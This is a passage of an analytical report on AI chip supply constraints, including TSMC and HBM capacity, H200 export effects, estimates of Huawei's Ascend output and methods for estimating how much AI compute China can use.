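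The packaging figure is the stronger evidence. Epoch AI measured packaging supply by capacity, so a share above 90% means the lines were nearly full. It measured HBM supply by sales, and since few other products use HBM, AI chips would account for most sales even if memory makers had idle factories. However, *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that all three memory makers had sold their entire HBM output through 2026, so their factories were not idle.

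### Why wafers became scarce within a year

The 12% share is an average across several manufacturing processes, so it can overstate the room for growth. TSMC made most of the AI chips sold in 2025 with its 5 nm family of processes. Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, uses the 3 nm process, as do Google's TPUv7 and Amazon's Trainium3. By Epoch AI's figures, 3 nm wafers made up only about 37% of the advanced supply in 2025. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI would take about 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

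TSMC also ran out of idle capacity. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3 nm lines were running at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at around 100% or more by the end of the year, partly because it postponed maintenance. Epoch AI estimates that 3 nm output rose 64% between the first and last quarters of 2025. Going from 70% to full use would by itself raise output by 43%, and TSMC can't repeat that increase.

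TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) put 3 nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, which was still too little to meet demand. If AI takes 60% of that capacity for a year, it will use about 1.2 million wafers, three times what the four designers used across all advanced processes in 2025. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same products, so the true increase could be smaller.

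Later reports suggest that the shortage has spread. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, September 2026) found all three in short supply. SemiAnalysis had described packaging as "tight but easing" earlier in the year, but *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware) reports eight-month waits for packaging equipment. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, is also short of optical components and circuit boards, according to *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (EconoTimes, December 4). CPUs could also run short. *台积电：预计Q4需求持续强劲 AI智能体的CPU需求远超目前供应能力* (东方财富网, 2026) reports that TSMC thinks AI agents need far more CPUs than the industry can currently supply.

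Forecasts of when the shortage will end have moved later. In April 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said supply would not meet demand until 2027. By October, the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, gives a slightly different account of the same call, in which Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow.

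### Why supply responds slowly

Logic dies and memory are both made in fabs, factories with clean rooms much cleaner than an operating theater. Building a fab takes two to four years, sometimes longer, according to CNAS. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei says that developing an entirely new process, building the capacity for it and reaching full production now takes five to seven years.

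The supply of wafers in 2026 therefore depends largely on what manufacturers decided to build a few years earlier. TSMC and the major memory makers were cautious, investing less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022 even though AI spending was rising sharply.

Their caution came from experience. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers canceled chip orders, expecting a slump. Demand for cars recovered, but by then chipmakers had promised the capacity to other customers, and carmakers were left with parking lots full of unfinished vehicles. CNAS cites an estimate that the chip shortage cost the car industry $210 billion in 2021. Buyers then placed duplicate orders to make sure they got enough chips. Manufacturers expanded to meet those orders and lost money when much of the demand turned out not to exist.

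When memory prices rise, manufacturers all build fabs, and by the time the fabs open there is often too much memory and prices collapse. The industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and has three main ones today. All three were losing money on memory and cutting investment in 2023 and 2024, when they would have needed to start building capacity for 2026.

AI companies could be over-ordering too. Wei said in November 2025 that demand for advanced capacity was about three times what TSMC could supply, but customers who expect rationing have a reason to order more than they need. He has said he is "very nervous" about whether the demand is real. TSMC now checks orders against its customers' finances, their data center construction and the available electricity, and it has sent a team to the United States to look at power and building sites. According to 박, the company still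 finds more demand than it can meet.

TSMC has responded by raising its capital spending from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and it plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Most of the new capacity will not help soon. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, TSMC's second Arizona fab should start mass production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional 3 nm fab in Taiwan should do so in the first half of 2028. New HBM fabs from SK Hynix and Micron will not reach mass production before 2027 either, according to IFP.

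In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm production. IFP reports that the two processes share 85% to 90% of their tools, so this is much faster than building a fab. However, the 5 nm lines make Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so converting tools to make Rubins reduces TSMC's capacity to make Blackwells.

### Phones and PCs

A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. A B300 has 288 GB of HBM, so the wafer area used for its memory could instead have produced about 860 to 1,150 GB of ordinary memory, enough for 54 to 72 laptops with 16 GB each. Each new generation of AI chips also tends to carry more memory, and denser designs no longer raise memory makers' output as quickly as they once did.

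The price of some kinds of DRAM rose by more than 600% in 2025, and the price of flash memory, which phones and computers use for storage, rose by more than 300%. CNAS cites analysts who expected the shortage and higher prices to shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. The shortage also affected Nvidia's gaming customers. IFP reports that the company canceled its plans for new gaming chips in 2026, the first year without a new release in nearly three decades.

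TSMC said on its July call that revenue from smartphone chips fell 4% from the previous quarter, while revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose 20%. Phone processors also use the 3 nm process, so falling phone sales can free some 3 nm wafers for AI. But AI companies can't take all of them because, CNAS reports, TSMC reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case demand for AI collapses.

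### When one buyer's chips displace another's

Unless a factory has spare capacity, it can't fill a Chinese order without delaying an American one, even if the Chinese customer wants an older chip. According to IFP, a Chinese order displaces an American one only if the two chips share an input, that input is scarce, and the manufacturer would otherwise have used it for American customers.

The H200 meets the first condition because it uses the same type of memory stack as Nvidia's newer B200. An H200 has six stacks and a B200 has eight, so the memory in 100,000 H200s could go into 75,000 B200s. Each B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200 on 8-bit numbers. If memory is the limit, American customers have to wait for about 1.7 times as much computing power as China receives. IFP calls this a maximum because the estimate assumes that memory makers cannot increase output at all.

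Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s for China between January and early March 2026, then stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. CNAS reports that Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered. Within weeks, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said H200 production was starting again.

This shows that Nvidia saw the two products as alternatives, but not how many Rubins it gained. The H200 and Rubin use different manufacturing processes and generations of HBM, so Nvidia couldn't simply swap one for the other. IFP itself expects such displacement to come more from sustained H200 production than from a short run.

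The argument is much weaker for chips that already exist. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and selling them would use no new wafers or memory. American buyers were not rushing to get them. Nvidia's combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025. But rental prices for H200s rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, so some Americans might have bought them at a lower price. Nvidia was reportedly offering them to Chinese customers for about $27,000, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on American websites. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling this stock would deprive American customers, and says BIS would need Nvidia's private order and pricing data to be sure.

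The reasoning also depends on chips being the tightest constraint. Some American companies had chips they couldn't power in 2024 and 2025, so selling a few more abroad would have done little to reduce the computing power they could use. The freed capacity also might not go to American AI companies. If Nvidia gave up production slots, for example, Apple could use them to make iPhone chips.

The argument also applies to countries other than China, since a chip sold to a French company leaves one fewer for an American company. CNAS still wants Washington to export chips aggressively to allies, partly because American companies run many of the data centers abroad and partly to keep allies from buying Chinese technology. Those may be good reasons, but they concern who should get the chips, and scarcity only makes that choice more pressing.

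Even at its largest, displacement is a smaller concern for the United States than the exports' effect on China. Making a million new H200s would delay at most 750,000 B200s, or about 1.7 million H100e, which is roughly 7% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. IFP estimates that a million H200s would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year.

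Over several years, the effect could reverse. Manufacturers build fabs when they expect enough orders to fill them, so steady Chinese demand could persuade TSMC and the memory makers to expand, and American customers could use some of the extra capacity. But if manufacturers decided in late 2026 to build new fabs, those fabs would add few wafers before 2029.

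## How many AI chips can Huawei make, and what are they worth?

IFP estimates that a million H200s would have about four times the computing power of the AI chips China makes in a year. That comparison depends on the size of China's output, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders have to estimate how many chips Huawei makes, and their figures for 2025 range from 200,000 to more than 800,000.

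### From 200,000 to "a few million"

The US government gave the lowest figure. On June 12, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), he was responding to lawmakers worried that China was gaining ground. Kessler also warned them against "a false sense of security".

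A month later, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) used the same number in a letter opposing H20 sales. Its chair, Moolenaar, argued that Huawei could not replace the H20 if Washington kept it out of China.

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 chips and called the 200,000 figure very inaccurate. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Epoch AI takes some of its data on Chinese memory production from SemiAnalysis.

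By December 2025, officials thought Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, although Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000. If Kessler was right in June, making a few million would have required at least a tenfold increase within a year. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reports that President Trump approved H200 sales after concluding that Huawei already offered comparable systems.

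| Who, and when | Estimate of Huawei's output | What it was used to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | At most 200,000 in 2025 | Export controls are limiting Huawei |
| Moolenaar, July 2025 | The same 200,000 | Don't sell China the H20 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 in 2025, then a fall | Tighten the controls on HBM |
| White House officials, December 2025 | "A few million" in 2026 | Selling the H200 carries little risk |
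| McGuire, December 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 in 2025; 1 or 2 million in 2026 | Don't sell China the H200 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 in 2025; 1.5 million in 2026 | Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 |

### Dies, chips and Chinese chips

Some of the disagreement is about whether to count chips or dies. A 910C contains two logic dies, and the older 910B contains one. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000 chips consists of 653,000 910Cs and about 152,000 910Bs, which together contain roughly 1.46 million dies. Confusing dies with chips can therefore make a figure wrong by almost a factor of two.

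McGuire writes that SemiAnalysis expected up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. SemiAnalysis's forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 chips was for 2026, so he seems to have attached it to the wrong year. He also described his high scenario of 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published almost the same number three months earlier. His main conclusion doesn't depend on either point, since Huawei is far behind Nvidia even in the high scenario.

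SemiAnalysis's wording is also confusing. It expected SMIC to produce a million "910Cs" and almost half a million "910Bs" in 2025, yet it says that with enough memory Huawei could have finished only 1.175 million chips, so the first two numbers are probably counts of dies, not finished chips.

A chip that Huawei sells as its own may also contain few important parts made in China. In a second letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cites the research firm TechInsights, which took apart a 910C and found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC through a company that hid the real customer.

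That stock was large enough to supply all of Huawei's early output. SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. If a fifth of the dies are lost in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, those chips would have needed 2.5 to 2.8 million dies. SMIC made some of those dies, according to SemiAnalysis, but Huawei's sales in those two years are poor evidence of what China can make by itself.

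### Why memory became the limit

SMIC's output depends on how many wafers it can process and how many of the dies on them work. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that its most advanced lines could process 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer has room for about 80 dies the size of the 910C's, which measure about 665 square millimeters each. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect. A simple model, which assumes that defects are scattered evenly, is

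share of dies that work = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Epoch AI uses a 137-square-millimeter Huawei phone chip as an example. If 70% of those chips work, there are about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. At that rate, only 18% of the 910C's dies would work. SMIC doesn't publish its real defect rate, and designers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part.

Even at an 18% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would provide 3.4 million good dies a year, enough for 1.7 million 910Cs before packaging losses. SemiAnalysis's conclusion that SMIC had enough capacity therefore still holds, but its estimate that the same number of wafers could produce millions of dies a month must be too high, since 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies, including defective ones.

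Memory was much harder to replace. A 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, and Chinese manufacturers were making almost none. BIS announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, by SemiAnalysis's count. The press had predicted the controls for months, and Chinese buyers accumulated about 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

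SemiAnalysis therefore expected Huawei to have more logic dies than it could use once the foreign memory ran out. It points out that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines. But logic dies were probably not plentiful either. Moolenaar's December letter cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity and putting Huawei's orders first.

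The memory shortage had become severe by late 2026. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM. An anonymous broker in Shenzhen said a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. That price comes from only one dealer, but *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up.

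### How Huawei redesigned its chips

Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, is slower than the 910C on 8-bit numbers. McGuire took this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make advanced chips. Epoch AI gives a compatible explanation, which is that the 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, and smaller dies waste less of a wafer when the defect rate is high.

At the defect rate from the phone-chip example, a wafer yields about 14 working 910C dies, enough for seven chips, or about 50 of the smaller Ascend 950 dies, enough for 25 chips. Each 950 has about two-thirds of the 910C's 8-bit speed, but a wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs.

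Huawei also divided the 950 into two products according to the memory it could get. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory, as much as the 910C, but half the bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks this memory is similar to LPDDR, the low-power type used in phones, which CXMT was already making in large quantities. Its evidence is the low bandwidth and a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Prefill can run on slower memory, so using the 950PR for it lets Huawei save its HBM for the 950DT.

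### What 1.5 million chips are worth

Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips Huawei could make in 2026 by calculating how many each source of memory could support. Converting those numbers to H100-equivalents gives the chips' computing power.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
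| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 0.58 | 867,000 |

Epoch AI's published total for Huawei is 880,000 H100e, the median of a model with many uncertain inputs. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, worth 23 million H100e. By these estimates, Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power, because the average Nvidia chip is worth 3.9 H100s and the average Huawei chip about 0.6. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's total reaches 6% of Nvidia's computing power.

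Counting chips also exaggerates Huawei's growth. Huawei made almost 90% more chips in 2026 than in 2025. If a 910B is worth half a 910C, the 2025 chips came to about 550,000 H100e, so the total computing power of the chips Huawei made grew by only about 60%.

Much of this is inference, as the 910C row shows. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million foreign memory stacks, or 10.4 million. It subtracts about 7.6 million for the chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, including packaging losses, which leaves enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. If Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, it would have kept enough of its stockpile for another 150,000. Epoch AI estimated the smuggling from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative.

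The 950DT figures are probably the weakest. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reached its planned HBM capacity only at the end of each year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Those two assumptions reduce the estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four. Later reports suggest that it was right to be cautious and may not have been cautious enough:

- Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that CXMT had planned to launch its HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had not yet placed orders for mass production.
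- In late November, Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, found that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume.
- CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) cites a research note that expects large shipments of the 950DT only at the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

If Huawei shipped no 950DTs in 2026, it would ship 1.18 million chips, equal to about 706,000 H100e, or 3% of Nvidia's total. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR is also a reported target, and nobody has published a count of actual shipments.

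Huawei's share is somewhat larger when measured by memory bandwidth. The 1.5 million chips together would have as much bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s, or between 5% and 6% of the bandwidth Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia. Half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs, whose slow memory keeps the share from being higher.

### Did production fall in 2026?

SemiAnalysis predicted in September 2025 that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. It estimated that CXMT could supply about 2 million stacks of HBM, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that Huawei could not make even a million chips without more foreign memory.

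Production seems to have nearly doubled instead. Most of the forecast error came from the 950PR. SemiAnalysis had considered that Huawei might use slower memory, but dismissed that memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. The foreign stockpile also lasted longer than it expected, and some smuggling continued.

The forecast was much more accurate for chips with HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's production of these chips fell slightly, from about 800,000 in 2025 to 750,000 in 2026. Its estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is also close to SemiAnalysis's forecast. But the type of 950DT that Epoch AI assumes has only 96 GB of memory, compared with 128 GB for a 910C, and Epoch AI expects about a third less Chinese HBM in gigabytes than SemiAnalysis did.

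This matters for the debate about H200 sales. A million H200s equal a million H100e, so IFP's ratio of four to one implies that China would make only about 250,000 H100e in 2026. SemiAnalysis's forecast is about the same. But if Epoch AI is right, Huawei alone made 880,000 H100e, and a million H200s would roughly match one year of its production. They would still be a large addition, especially because an H200 has three times the memory bandwidth of a 950PR.

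### 2028 and 2030

For later years, Epoch AI first estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, because Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers want it too. In this model, Huawei's output reaches about 1 million H100e in 2028, while Nvidia's approaches 100 million.

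Epoch AI divides the difference into three parts: how many wafers go into HBM for each company, how efficiently those wafers become usable HBM, and how much computing power each chip has per gigabyte of it. The first two together give Nvidia's lead in usable HBM, so

Nvidia's lead in computing power = its lead in usable HBM × its lead in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
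| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

As CXMT expands, Huawei is limited less by memory and more by the slower speed of its chips. Epoch AI's estimates are very uncertain, partly because Nvidia hasn't settled how much memory its 2028 chips will have, but Nvidia's lead remains more than 20-fold even at the extremes of the estimated ranges.

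The 1% figure for 2028 is a low scenario because it leaves out chips with other kinds of memory. Leaving them out of Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would cut it to about 120,000 H100 equivalents, a seventh of the full figure. If including them also raised Huawei's 2028 output sevenfold, Huawei would still produce only about 7% as much computing power as Nvidia.

More smuggling wouldn't close the gap either. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would reach 11% of Nvidia's output if it smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese makers. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and several times that at the Shenzhen broker's price.

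Epoch AI made a rougher and deliberately optimistic calculation for 2030. If China's memory makers process 2 million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e that year. That would be 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

Huawei now aims to improve chip performance sevenfold over two generations, up from fourfold in its earlier plan, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's analysis. Part of the gain comes from designing the chips for lower-precision numbers, so the gain would be smaller on 8-bit work. CFi.CN lists the next training chip, the 960DT, at 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about the same as an H100. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia through 2030.

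It is unclear whose memory the 960DT will use. CFi.CN calls Huawei's own HBM design a breakthrough, and *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei will present it at a conference in February 2027. But Stan reports that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which US rules bar both companies from selling to China. Both companies told The Information that they follow the export rules. Huawei may well have designed good memory but have no one who can make enough of it.

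Huawei plans to stack logic dies on top of each other, which it calls LogicFolding. This would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography machines. Huawei is starting with phone chips because their dies are small. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of all two-die stacks will have two good dies. At the same defect rate, only about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimeter dies would have two good dies. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to use stacked logic in 2028.

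### Is Huawei underrated?

Huawei's chips compare less well on peak arithmetic speed than on some other measures. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing power per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. For a company that mainly needs to produce tokens, the 950DT could be a reasonable purchase even without export controls. Huawei is also unusually good at linking many chips together, as its CloudMatrix system shows.

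Chinese developers are also turning to Huawei's chips. According to the research note that CFi.CN cites, ByteDance and Alibaba are ordering and testing the 950PR, and several model developers have confirmed that the 950DT can train models with 10 trillion parameters or more. That would be a clear improvement on DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips, but CFi.CN gives no test results. Epoch AI finds that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. It also thinks Huawei's software could improve quickly if Chinese labs keep finding its faults, particularly since the 950 supports a programming style similar to the one used for Nvidia's chips.

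Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That is believable, but it is weak evidence of quality, because Washington and Beijing have both kept Nvidia's chips out of the country. China's cheap energy is a more durable advantage, but it doesn't help Huawei make more chips.

Better systems and software can increase the value of each chip, but Huawei's average chip would have to be worth 26 times its rated speed to match Nvidia's total output in 2026, and no plausible correction is that large. Even the White House's "few million" 910Cs would have fallen short. Three million of them would be worth 2.3 million H100e, a tenth of Nvidia's output, and Huawei would have needed 24 million stacks of HBM to make them.

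Matching Nvidia is a demanding test, though, since Nvidia supplies most of the world. Even at a few percent of Nvidia's output, Huawei can supply a Chinese lab with enough chips for a large training run, if the lab can get them to work together and other customers don't need them for inference. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and the chips Huawei is estimated to make in 2026 have more than 400 times the peak speed of that cluster.

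## How well can anyone count the chips a country can use?

Huawei's output is only part of what Chinese developers can use. They also have foreign chips, some bought legally and some smuggled in, and they rent chips in other countries. Nobody outside China has a full inventory, so researchers estimate the total from sales, customs records, satellite photographs and the amount of work that Chinese AI systems do.

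### Adding up the sources

Aqib Zakaria made the most detailed count for ChinaTalk in April 2026, and concluded that China could use about 2.8 million H100e.

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 175,000 |
| Diverted (smuggled) chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 1,151,500 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 540,000 |
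| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 3 million |

Legal purchases are the easiest to count because Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue. Epoch AI, whose data Zakaria uses, estimates how much of Nvidia's revenue came from each model and divides that by reported prices. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the controls.

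Huawei accounts for 78% of the computing power in the domestic line. Nine other Chinese companies, led by Alibaba's chip business T-Head, sold almost as many chips as Huawei (about 1.2 million, compared with 1.25 million), but their chips total only 204,000 H100e. The range is wide partly because the speeds of Chinese chips are uncertain. Several of these companies plan to list on a stock exchange, and their prospectuses should make the sales figures more reliable.

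Diverted and rented chips make up about half of the total but more than three-quarters of the uncertainty. Zakaria's overall range appears to run from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. That makes it too wide, unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the 90% range is closer to 2.2–4 million. Even this narrower range assumes that the ranges for diverted and rented chips are right, and those depend heavily on guesswork.

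### How one criminal case changed the estimate

For 2024, Zakaria relied on CNAS (2025), which estimated that smugglers brought in from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. He counted each chip as one H100. But CNAS's estimate included older A100s, so Epoch AI converts it to about 103,000 H100 equivalents.

For 2025, Zakaria ran a simulation like the one Epoch AI used to estimate chip production, with 200,000 random draws, and got a median of 240,000 H100e. After American prosecutors charged people at the server maker Supermicro over the diversion of about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, he raised his lower bound for smuggling, and the median rose to 312,000.

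One case raised the estimate by 30%, although the number of chips in China had not changed. Such estimates rise when investigators succeed, so a year with many prosecutions can be mistaken for one with heavy smuggling.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts from public allegations of smuggling, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. The estimated total depends on what share of smuggling has come to light, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If every allegation is accurate, a share of 80% implies a total of 375,000 H100e, and 10% implies 3 million. Epoch AI's central guess of 25% is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

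After allowing for false allegations and averaging in a second estimate based on sales inside China, Epoch AI arrives at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is 47% more computing power than ChinaTalk's estimate but only about 23% more chips, because Epoch AI assumes that a larger share of the chips were from the newer Blackwell generation. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both borrowed from CNAS's model, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

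Trade records provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At the computing power per dollar that Epoch AI assumes for the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100e. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and some of these servers may already be included in the count from public allegations.

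### How much does China rent?

Remote access is the largest line and has the widest range. Zakaria listed the overseas clusters that Chinese companies are known to use, most importantly one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and added an allowance for unreported clusters. He also asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none would tell him.

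King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set upper and lower limits. King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 through 2025 and subtracted those sold to China, those whose owners don't rent them out and those the leading American labs use. That left about 9 million H100e as the most China could be renting. Reported deals gave a minimum of 670,000, and King thinks the real figure is probably close to that. The upper limit is so much higher because outsiders can rule out little without the cloud companies' records.

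Even worldwide totals can contain errors as large as China's whole rented supply. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice in its ownership data, once under Oracle and once under "Other". The mistake added about 1 million H100e, or 5% of the world total.

### Working backward from use

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated how much compute China's AI systems need. He and Zakaria did not compare results until both had finished, and he also arrived at 2.8 million H100e. His calculation has four steps:

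1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses of finished models keep about 237,000 H100e busy at any moment.
2. Inference chips are busy about 55% of the time, so this work requires 237,000 ÷ 0.55, or about 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip that runs for four months a year at 80% utilization provides 2,336 hours, so training requires about 128,000 H100e.
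4. Together these come to about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that only 20% of China's chips are working at any given moment, and 558,000 ÷ 0.2 is about 2.8 million.

Many of the inputs are guesses. For example, Corvino assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much AI compute as American ones, and he increased DeepSeek's reported training hours by half because he suspects Chinese labs of underreporting. He is least sure of his estimate of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial systems.

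The fourth step affects the total most. The total is 1.9 million chips if 30% of them are working and 5.6 million if 10% are, so almost any supply estimate in ChinaTalk's own range would have seemed consistent with the calculation.

The fourth step also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips waiting for the next run. By Corvino's figures, only about 271,000 chips are working at any moment, 237,000 on inference and an average of 34,000 on training. If those are 20% of all the chips, the total is about 1.4 million, which is half his published result and below Zakaria's range.

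So the match between the two estimates is only weak evidence that 2.8 million is right. The estimates do make it hard to believe that China has only 200,000 H100e, or as many as 20 million. ChinaTalk itself says it is confident only of the order of magnitude.

### Counting from a satellite photograph

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so satellite images of the cooling equipment on a data center's roof show roughly how much power the computers inside can use. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China.

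Cottier and Bye first excluded the campus's northern zone, where the buildings look nearly identical to the others but have far fewer cooling towers, too few for powerful AI chips. They then estimated from the type, size and number of cooling units that the four remaining buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

Epoch AI then had to work out which buildings were running. One satellite photograph showed water vapor above a cooling tower. Another showed colored "ghosts" around the fans, a sign that they were spinning, because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments. Epoch AI's dated record of the site, *Huawei Horinger*, also mentions cars parked outside one building. Three of the four buildings appeared to be operating by August 2026. Epoch AI assumes that 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district, which gives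 about 170 megawatts for the three buildings.

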